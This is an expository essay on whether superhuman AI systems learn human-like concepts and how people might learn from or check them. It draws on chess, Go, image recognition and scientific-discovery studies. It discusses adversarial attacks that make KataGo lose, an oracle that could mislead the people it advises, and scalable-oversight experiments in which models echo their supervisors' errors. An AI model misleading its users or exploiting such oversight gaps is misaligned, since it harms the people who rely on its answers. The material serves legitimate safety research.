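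In the chess experiment, the vote helped most in a few positions. Lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move, and the vote removes many of these blunders.

The network can't correct a mistake that most players share. If six of ten players make the same mistake, the network will make it too. It also can't find a winning move that nobody in the data plays. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players' moves were not varied enough. They counted the moves that people chose in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play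 like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes, presumably because the 2000 player knows things the 1500 player doesn't.

The result shows that human data doesn't limit a system to the level of any one person, but the researchers warn that it is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert. Voting doesn't remove the predictable errors that people share, and those same errors push a reporter towards becoming a human simulator.

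### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess as well as Go, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues investigated whether it had nonetheless learned concepts familiar to human players, such as whether a player is in check or can capture the enemy queen, and how safe her king is. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was one of the researchers.

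For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe to the numbers in one layer of the network, using up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training. The probes did poorly on the untrained network, but for many concepts their accuracy began to rise steeply after about 32,000 training steps. The values AlphaZero assigned to the pieces also became similar to those given in chess books. Kramnik, who studied games between different versions before he saw the other results, noticed a similar order of learning. The program first learned what the pieces were worth, and later which attacks on a king would succeed.

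AlphaZero can't have learned these concepts from people. It probably acquired them because they help any player, human or machine, win at chess. A system that learns without human examples may therefore still develop many human concepts, at least where those concepts fit its subject.

AlphaZero's internal numbers matched human chess concepts only partly, and some of the matches got worse as AlphaZero improved. For example, Stockfish, a leading chess program, assesses threats with a formula written by people. AlphaZero's numbers came to match this formula more closely, then less closely. McGrath and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns without deciding in advance what they should mean, and they couldn't explain most of those they found in the later layers.

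Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but low accuracy doesn't show that those representations can't be translated into human concepts. A simple probe can miss information that a network stores in a complicated form, and a network that has already used a concept to choose a move may no longer need to store it.

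AlphaZero's choice of openings also developed differently from people's. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, people overwhelmingly began by advancing the pawn in front of the king, and tried more alternatives only later. AlphaZero started by treating all twenty legal first moves as equally good and then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the two histories differ. One possible reason is that the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its early, unskilled play.

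Some of AlphaZero's preferences were accidents of training. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two popular replies that many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Before searching ahead, two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. Someone who consulted only one network might have mistaken an arbitrary preference for an insight. Training a system several times and comparing the answers would expose some arbitrary preferences, though the networks could all still make the same mistake.

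### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in the machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They released an early version of the work in 2023 and published *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* in 2025. They chose chess partly because centuries of recorded play give a good picture of what people already know.

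The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 Elo points stronger than the other, so these positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late. AlphaZero plans by following possible sequences of moves. For each position, the researchers took the sequence it preferred and some it had rejected.

A concept, in their method, is a list of weights, **v**, one for each number in a layer of the network. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for a position. They looked for the list that would

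minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here **z**⁺ₜ stands for the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred sequence, and **z**⁻ₜ for its numbers after *t* moves of a rejected one. The preferred sequence must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Keeping the total size of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, so the result is called a sparse vector.

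One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied contains 16,384 numbers, but suppose a layer contained only three. After one move they are (5, 2, 1) in the preferred sequence and (1, 2, 4) in the rejected one, and after two moves they are (4, 0, 3) and (2, 6, 3). With the weights (1, 0, 0), the preferred sequence scores 5 against 1 after one move and 4 against 2 after two. The first number alone is enough to separate the sequences, so whatever it represents may be a reason for AlphaZero's choice.

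Many of the vectors the researchers found were useless because they represented familiar ideas or worked in only one position. To find out whether a vector represented something teachable, the researchers collected other positions in which it separated the preferred sequence of moves from a rejected one. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the puzzles, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

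Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's in 8,269, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games lacked. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every thousand candidates, about 17 would have survived both filters.

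One surviving concept involved a move that looks like a waste of time. A grandmaster given the puzzle put the bishop on e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king so badly that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible exchange, and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

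The four grandmasters had all held world titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and the lines of play behind them. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any of the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
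|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

These results are encouraging but rest on few scores. If studying had made no difference, and each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been about a 5% chance of eight or more rising. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight rises and two falls, that average must have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than they report. They call the human study preliminary.

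Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters. They had compared the student program with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games before solving the second set of puzzles. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual moves. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a good alternative would have counted as a failure.

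The experiment used only concepts selected for being teachable, so its result is harder to generalise. It can show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but not how much. The filter tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concepts, which doesn't guarantee that a person can, and the grandmasters did not improve on five of them. The filter may also have removed ideas that are hard to teach anyone from a few examples.

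The ideas that survived mostly combined familiar ones, such as provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, in unfamiliar ways, so the experiment gives little evidence about concepts that people can't form at all. But although Schut and colleagues found the ideas hard to describe, the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them from examples. If so, the lack of a good verbal translation, which is central to arguments about untranslatable concepts, may not always stop people from learning what a machine has learned.

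### What Go players learned

Go players have been studying with superhuman programs for years, so they provide a much larger test. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It judged each move by comparing it with what a superhuman program would have played. Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after such programs appeared.

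*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes two other studies. In one, the quality of moves had been fairly stable until a strong program became freely available in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Younger players improved more. In the other study, some Korean players couldn't use the new programs because they were in the army. They didn't improve significantly, while players who could use the programs did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although army life may also have interfered with practice in other ways.

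It is harder to tell whether the players understood the machines or only memorised their moves. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* claims that people can only memorise such moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, as they would if players were copying. Shin and colleagues found that professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before, and that these moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore. But a professional could have memorised a new move from a program at home, and it would still have counted as new.

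The grandmasters' test was far smaller but is better evidence on this point, because they had to find moves in positions they had not studied. We can't conclude much from either kind of evidence about subjects in which people can't question a superhuman machine every day and see the results within hours. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) describes games as still a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems.

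### Partners for weaker players

A machine can also help people who never acquire its knowledge. But its best move may be a bad one if a weaker partner has to make the next move.

In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a chess program meant to make human mistakes. They used a network similar to AlphaZero's but trained it to predict the moves of people on Lichess. They trained different versions on players at different ratings, and each was best at predicting players near its own level. Maia predicts human moves considerably better than stronger chess programs do. With it, developers can also choose how human-like a program's moves are, and researchers have since tried to do the same with systems outside games.

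Karim Hamade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, paired strong chess programs with versions of Maia that played like weak humans. In one kind of game, a coin toss before each turn decided which partner would move. In another, one partner chose the type of piece and the other decided where to move it. The researchers designed several programs to allow for a weak partner's mistakes. These programs beat a leading program based on AlphaZero in the team games, even though they were weaker than it at ordinary chess.

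Suppose a team can launch a daring attack that wins if it finds five difficult moves in a row and loses if it misses one. A program that assumes perfect play will choose the attack. But if a coin toss may give any of those moves to a beginner, the team would do better with a slower plan that survives a few mistakes.

An oracle's answers might need similar adjustment. A treatment that works only with perfect timing may be the best answer for a research hospital but a poor one for a village clinic. To find a better answer for the clinic, the oracle would have to predict what the staff could do and where they would go wrong, but it wouldn't have to think like them. The same ability would make it better at misleading them, so people still need to know whether a system is honest, even if it is a good partner.

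The weak players in these experiments were also programs. Maia's moves resemble people's, but it can't ask for an explanation, lose confidence in its partner or learn during a game. The experiments show that a stronger program isn't necessarily a more useful partner for a weaker player, but they don't show how well the adjusted programs would work with real beginners.

### Losing to a player anyone could beat

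Superhuman programs also fail in ways people don't expect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an attacking program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

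The attacker could win even when KataGo took ten million steps of search before each move. KataGo was skilled at ordinary Go but also made errors that were alien to people, and its long record of wins had not revealed them.

KataGo's weakness suggests that an oracle's record may be a poor guide to its reliability. People discovered the weakness because KataGo lost games that they could see it should have won, but they would get no such warning on questions they can't check. However, people may find it easier to notice errors they would never make themselves, since they are likely to accept errors they share with the machine.

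KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attackers that researchers trained against the improved versions. One attacker won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The main developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker still won 56% of its games against the version from May, even when KataGo searched heavily before each move. The extra training did not remove the weakness, but it may have reduced the range of attacks that work, since the new attackers won less often than the original one had against the undefended program.

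## Experiments that make systems more or less like people

Image-recognition programs have a weakness much like KataGo's. One program labelled the altered gorilla photograph a school bus. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and the alterations can be too slight for a person to notice. Many researchers treated these errors as accidents, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the network is often responding to real patterns that people can't see. If so, restricting a network to what people can see would deprive it of useful information.

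### Patterns that people can't see

Suppose that in a collection of photographs, cats' fur leaves a faint pattern of pixels that are alternately one brightness level too light and one too dark, on a scale of 256 levels. Nobody would notice it, but a network can add up the differences across a thousand pixels and use the total to recognise cats. The pattern is also fragile, because anyone can reverse it by changing each pixel by two levels.

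Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any calculation that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change anyone could make to the image. They asked whether ordinary photographs contain features that are useful but not robust.

The experiment started with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. For each photograph, the researchers picked a class at random, adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary network put the photograph in that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new labels look meaningless, but a new network trained only on this altered collection correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

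Some of the visible content might still have helped the network, so the researchers made a second set in which that content could only mislead. Every dog now had the same wrong label, perhaps "cat", and every cat had another, perhaps "ship". A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call every ordinary dog a cat. The network trained on this set still got 43.7% right. The researchers repeated both tests on a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

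| What the network learned from | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, visible content misleading | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The invisible patterns clearly carry information about what the photographs show. But the test and training photographs came from the same collections, so some of the patterns may have more to do with how people took or stored the pictures than with cats. Such patterns would be useless on pictures from another source.

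Developers can use robust training to teach a network to ignore fragile patterns. At each step, a program searches for the small change to an image that would most increase the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image. The features that survive are closer to human perception, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of this research. Robust training can reduce accuracy, depending on the problem. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical case with two overlapping clouds of points, and found that robust training prevents the network from learning the most accurate way to tell them apart. They also describe a very similar case in which one rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and only robust training finds it.

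The patterns also make a network's answers harder to explain. Pointing to a dog's ears and tail would not fully explain the label "dog" if the network relied partly on invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. To get such an explanation, developers would have to train the network differently, because a method that only makes explanations look sensible would hide the patterns the network used.

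A machine's strange mistake doesn't always mean it has noticed something people missed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered images that exploit useful patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network without adding or removing any feature of the data.

### Grouping things as people do

Robust training makes a network's features more human-like as a side effect. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measured this likeness directly and asked whether it helps. Their measure, representational alignment, is how closely the similarities between a network's representations match the similarities people see. For example, most people would judge a lizard to be more like a frog than a fern. The network is aligned with them on this if the numbers it uses to represent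 the lizard are closer to those for the frog than to those for the fern.

They expected a U-shaped relation between alignment and few-shot learning, which is learning a new category from only a few examples. Their argument imagines that Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. She tells him where it belongs by comparing it with objects they both know, for example by saying that it is more like a lemon than a tennis ball. If the two disagree about a fraction ε of such comparisons, each answer gives Bob at most this many bits of useful information:

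1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

If they never disagree, this equals 1. If they disagree about one comparison in ten, Bob needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and if they disagree about three in ten, he needs about 8.4 times as many. At five in ten, her answers are no more useful to him than coin tosses. But if they disagree about nine in ten, he can assume the opposite of each answer and again needs only about 1.9 times as many.

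Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most human-like models were by far the best at learning from few examples, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The order was the same on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that most networks misclassify. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models classified 60% of these photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five closest to average and 31% for the five least human-like.

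The argument about Alice and Bob may not explain why the least human-like models did well. It applies to them only if they disagree with people more than half the time. A network that had its own way of grouping things would agree about half the time and, by that argument, should do worst. But the researchers took the middle of the U to be the average alignment of their 491 models, which need not be near 50%. The least human-like models may have done well for some other reason, such as their design. The BEiT family of models had very low alignment throughout but learned well from few examples.

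These models also differed in many ways besides alignment. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead changed the alignment of existing networks and measured the effects. They used human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which a person picks which of three pictures doesn't belong. They adjusted a large network, the teacher, until it predicted these answers about as well as possible, given how much people disagreed. They then used the teacher to pick the odd one out in a great many new sets of three pictures, and trained other networks to match its choices.

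Before this training, one network's numbers for lizards were close to its numbers for some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures and backgrounds. Afterwards, they were close to its numbers for other animals. The largest changes came in comparisons between broadly different kinds of thing. The original networks chose the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of these comparisons (guessing would give 33%). The retrained networks agreed with the majority at least 65% of the time, more often than individual people agreed with one another.

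The networks also became better at other tasks. The researchers gave them one labelled example of each class in ten collections of images, and accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every network improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Their uncertainty also became more like people's, in that they were less sure about the sets of pictures that people took longer to judge.

This is better evidence that human-like concepts can help, because the researchers changed the networks themselves. Some of the gain could still have come from the teacher, a large network with knowledge of its own. The tests also favoured human concepts, since people had chosen the categories. A network that groups lizards with animals has an advantage when asked which pictures show animals. Sucholutsky and Griffiths don't expect the same advantage in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where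 people's ways of grouping things may not help. They argue that a machine in those fields should match the laws that govern the molecules.

### Learning from a machine that groups things differently

People might find a machine easier to learn from if it groups things as they do. Suppose an expert sorts mushrooms by their gills and her student sorts them by colour. She shows him one poisonous mushroom that is typical of its kind, and it happens to be red. He wrongly concludes that red mushrooms are poisonous and brown ones are safe, even though everything she told him was true.

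Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested this with 480 people. A machine teacher and a human student each had the same items, either plain squares or stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged on a grid with similar items close together. The teacher knew which category each item belonged to and revealed one example from each, and the student had to label the rest. The researchers shuffled the student's grid to control how closely it matched the teacher's. They also worked out how students would have done if the teacher had got some of the labels wrong.

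People generally learned more from a teacher whose arrangement matched theirs. A teacher who made no mistakes but had an alignment of 0.3 (1 is a perfect match) produced about the same results as one who got 40% of the labels wrong but had an alignment of 0.8.

These results don't show that people should prefer an inaccurate oracle that thinks as they do. The students had a single lesson and couldn't ask questions or find out how reliable the teacher was. They also had little chance to rearrange their own ideas, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles may have done. When each category filled one column of the grid, the advantage of a close match was less clear, apparently because people didn't expect categories to have that shape.

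A teacher may not need to think like its student if it can predict how the student will interpret an example. In computer simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues let a teacher test examples on a model of each student before choosing which to use. With one student, this worked as well as a perfect match between teacher and student. The advantage of testing shrank quickly as the class grew and the students' arrangements varied more, because one set of examples had to suit everybody. If the same is true of people, an oracle could explain an answer better to one person it knows well than to the public.

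### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Human-likeness in errors, however, makes a machine's mistakes harder for people to correct, because a person can correct a mistake only if she doesn't make it too. Suppose a person gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a machine gets 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, she will correctly answer about 8 of the 10 questions that the machine gets wrong, since she answers 80% correctly overall. If the machine errs only where she does, she will get all 10 wrong too and can't correct any of them.

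| | Independent errors | Machine errs only where the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors that the person gets right | 8 | 0 |
| Questions both get wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Questions only one gets right | 26 | 10 |
| Best possible joint score | 98 | 90 |

To reach 98, the person needs a way to settle the 26 questions that only one of them gets right. The machine is right on 18 of these, so if she always trusts it, they will score only 90. Making different errors helps them only if she can check the answers they disagree about, for example by looking them up or following a proof.

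A more human-like machine could therefore be more accurate alone but less useful to a person working with it. Suppose developers retrain the machine in the example and cut its errors from 10 to 5, but the person also makes all five. The machine's score rises from 90 to 95, while the best possible joint score falls from 98 to 95. Muttenthaler and colleagues' networks made fewer errors on ImageNet-A after their training, but that doesn't show whether people would also make the remaining errors.

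Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, recommend building AI to complement people rather than imitate them. They base this on the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a group can do better than its members if they have independent information and approach a problem differently. This finding is a good reason to expect a benefit, but it doesn't show how much the errors of people and machines overlap. ImageNet-A gives some evidence that their errors differ, because people do better than networks on its photographs. But those photographs were chosen because networks got them wrong, so the results don't show how often a person would catch a machine's mistake on ordinary questions.

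When nobody can answer a question, a person can't check a machine's answer against a known one, but she could compare the answers of several machines. If two machines each get 10 of 100 questions wrong and their errors are independent, they will share only one error on average, and comparing their answers would expose each machine's other nine. The comparison would expose no errors if both machines made the same ten.

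*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much language models' mistakes overlap. The measure has to adjust for chance, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81 of 100 questions even if their errors are unrelated. The paper reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both results weaken the case for having one machine check another, especially when the answers are too hard for people to check.

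Machines can also share errors that no person would make. A photograph altered to fool one network often fools others with a different design. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the same invisible patterns from the same data. They trained five kinds of network on their misleading photographs, and the kinds that learned most from the invisible patterns were also fooled most often by photographs altered to fool another network. Training networks to resemble people might not make them more independent of one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their networks became more similar to one another as they became more human-like, presumably because the researchers were training them all to match the same set of judgements.

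### Hypotheses that scientists were unlikely to consider

Maia's developers could choose how human-like its chess moves were by choosing whose games it learned from. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a similar control for scientific hypotheses. They studied one simple kind of discovery, the first report that a known material has a known useful property, for example that a drug treats a certain disease.

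They first modelled which discoveries scientists were in a position to make. Their program starts from a property, picks a random paper about it, then picks an author or a material from that paper. It then moves to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. If these random walks often lead from a property to a material, researchers have many chances to connect the two, through their own work, their reading or their colleagues. A second program treats each walk as a sentence and gives every material and property a list of numbers, much as Word2Vec does for words.

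The researchers had the program use only papers from before 2001 to choose 50 materials likely to have a property such as thermoelectricity, the ability to turn heat into electricity. They then counted how many of the 50 had been reported to have the property by the end of 2018. On average, the program made about twice as many correct predictions as an earlier system that used only the text of abstracts. When it predicted drugs for each of 100 diseases, its precision was 43% higher than that of a system that ignored who wrote the papers.

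The largest gain was for COVID-19. Between 36% and 38% of the program's choices entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the system that used only text. The higher figure is 3.8 times 10%, an increase of 280%, although Sourati and Evans describe their improvement as "up to 400%". In the tests on materials, part of the gain did not depend on information about authors, because a version that ignored authors still did much better than the earlier system. Sourati and Evans suspect that irrelevant words in the abstracts had misled the earlier system.

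These results show that the program is good at predicting what scientists will do. For example, it correctly predicted trials of progesterone, which entered two trials after researchers noticed that fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19. The prediction counted as correct once a trial began, whether or not the drug helped patients.

Sourati and Evans then used the model to avoid ideas that scientists were likely to think of. An older example shows why this might be worthwhile. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked thick blood to Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, and another reported that fish oil thins blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment. Any doctor could understand the idea, but hardly anyone had read both groups of papers.

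To find such ideas, the program gives every material two scores for a property. The first estimates how scientifically plausible the pairing is, based on how the literature uses the two terms. The second measures how far apart the material and the property are in the network of researchers and papers. The setting β controls the balance between the scores. At −1 the program chooses whatever is most familiar to scientists, at 0 it considers only plausibility, and at 1 it chooses whatever is least familiar, even if it is implausible. Sourati and Evans call the unfamiliar choices "alien" hypotheses. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls this kind of AI a "cultural alien", because scientists can still understand its ideas.

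Scientists reported fewer of the program's choices as β rose, and usually took longer to reach those they did report. This confirms that raising β steers the program away from what people are about to find, but it doesn't show whether the remaining hypotheses are any good. Nobody had tested most of them, so Sourati and Evans scored them with existing theory. For thermoelectric materials, they used the calculated power factor, which reflects how well a material generates electricity from heat. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's targets are to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* reports such scores for 176 of the 400 diseases in this part of the study.

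The average scores stayed high until β reached about 0.4, although scientists had reported far fewer of the hypotheses at that value. In the cases the researchers examined, the best averages were higher than those of published discoveries. Values of β between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the most consistent balance of plausible and unfamiliar ideas. Evans's explanation is that scientists "stay close to the pack" and use up the ideas near their existing work before trying others (UChicago News, *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*).

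He may be right, but high theoretical scores are weak evidence for it. A material with a good power factor can still make a poor generator if it conducts heat too well. A drug that acts near a disease's proteins might make the disease worse. Published discoveries may also have lower scores because scientists prefer materials that are cheap, safe or easy to make. And since people built the theories behind the scores, a correct hypothesis that contradicted those theories would probably score badly. Sourati and Evans accept that the scores are conservative, but they would need laboratory results to support their claim that hypotheses in the best range are very likely to succeed.

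### Ranking combinations of ideas

Artiles and colleagues apply the same approach to research on language models. They use the 273 building blocks from their 16,068 papers, and rank every combination of three blocks by

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Coherence is how plausibly the blocks fit together in one paper, and unavailability is how far they lie from the past work of any group of authors. The researchers use groups so that one person who has published on everything can't make an idea count as available. Both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose one combination scores 2 for coherence and 0 for unavailability, and another scores 0.5 and 2. With β at 0, the first ranks higher, 2 to 0.5. At 0.7, the setting the researchers used to generate ideas, the second ranks higher, 1.55 to 0.6.

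Their most impressive results come from lower settings of β. They ranked 1.14 million combinations using only data from before 2025, and 2,424 of those combinations later appeared in 2025 papers. A random choice of 10,000 would have included about 21 of them. With β at 0, the top 10,000 included 762, or 35.9 times chance. This setting ignores unavailability, so the result shows that the researchers can predict ordinary research. Their best result for strictly novel combinations was 3.24 times chance, with β at 0.4, when the list included 40 of them. At 0.6 the list included only 31 combinations that appeared in 2025, about 1.5 times chance, and at 0.9 it included none.

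Those low numbers don't show that the unfamiliar combinations were bad. If the method works as its designers hope, it finds ideas that researchers won't have for years, and a one-year test counts those ideas as failures, just as it does nonsensical ones. A success means only that somebody published a paper combining those three blocks, not that the idea was true or important.

To judge quality more directly, Artiles and colleagues asked ten people with postgraduate degrees to rate ten ideas from each of several methods. Their method and Claude, Anthropic's language model, both averaged 4.03. Random combinations averaged 3.75, and Google's Gemini averaged 3.68. Claude had written up every combination as a proposal, which may have made even the random ones sound sensible. With so few ideas and such small differences, the ratings are weak evidence that careful selection made individual ideas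 better.

In a larger comparison judged by another language model, the new method won 55.6% of its contests, against 54.4% for Gemini and 41.1% for random combinations. But the researchers had told the judge to prefer plausible ideas that existing researchers were unlikely to have, which is what their method selects for. This gave the method an advantage, so the results are weak evidence about which ideas were most worth pursuing.

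The method's clearer advantage is variety. By the researchers' measure, its 300 combinations contained about 225 distinct ideas, while 300 that Claude chose in separate requests contained only about 57. When Claude could see its earlier choices, it produced about 198. The researchers also had an automated system develop ten ideas from each method, run small experiments and write reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, but eight of the ten finished reports were. None of the new method's ideas shifted towards that subject. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an automated researcher could start with an unusual idea and still end up studying a familiar topic.

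Variety gives scientists more ideas to test, but they still have to test them. Swanson's suggestion about fish oil was plausible and unfamiliar from the start, but doctors learned whether he was right only by giving fish oil to patients in a controlled trial.

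## Experiments in checking answers the checker could not produce

People won't be able to test everything an oracle tells them the way doctors could test fish oil on patients. Researchers can study how well people would cope by choosing questions that are too hard for a checker but not for the researchers. A weak checker, such as a small language model or a person working outside her field, stands in for humanity, and a stronger model or an expert stands in for the oracle. The researchers hide the right answers from the checker and count how often the checker comes to believe the right answer.

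Somebody has to know the answers, so these experiments can't include an oracle that surpasses everyone. Researchers can make the judge weaker by choosing one that knows less or has a smaller network, by giving it less time, or by hiding a document from it. The results depend a good deal on which method they choose.

### Questions that web searches don't settle

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for doctorates in those subjects wrote the questions. Other experts in the same subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% not counting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

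At the time, GPT-4 scored 39%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers usually report scores on a more carefully vetted subset of 198 questions, so the 96% may not be directly comparable with the experts' 65%. But experts whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored only about 70% on that subset, so the best models now score well above the kind of experts who wrote the answer key.

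This makes the remaining errors hard to interpret. If the experts' shared misconceptions made the answer key wrong on 4% of questions, a truthful oracle would score only 96%, and a human simulator would do better. When experts knew much more than the model, any disagreement with the key was probably the model's mistake. Now someone has to investigate each disagreement, and may need a model's help.

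GPQA is still useful for experiments on checking because people from other fields find its questions hard. Researchers could have a model write arguments for both right and wrong answers, then count how often those people were fooled. But to test whether a model is right where experts are wrong, researchers need answers that come from something other than expert opinion, such as new measurements or formal proofs.

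### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

An oracle trained on people's labels might learn to repeat their mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of training at OpenAI with a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they trained another copy on correct answers.

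They measured success by the share of the gap that the large model, the student, recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, its student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker system from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions, including ones that contradicted the supervisor. But students recovered much less when they predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and no method worked well on every task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training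 on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. In the experiments, students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their supervisors on a larger share of questions than the supervisors got right, which would be impossible if they shared no errors. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, its student gets 80 right, and the two give the same answer to 80. They must then both be right on 65 and both be wrong on 15, so the student has repeated half of the supervisor's 30 errors.

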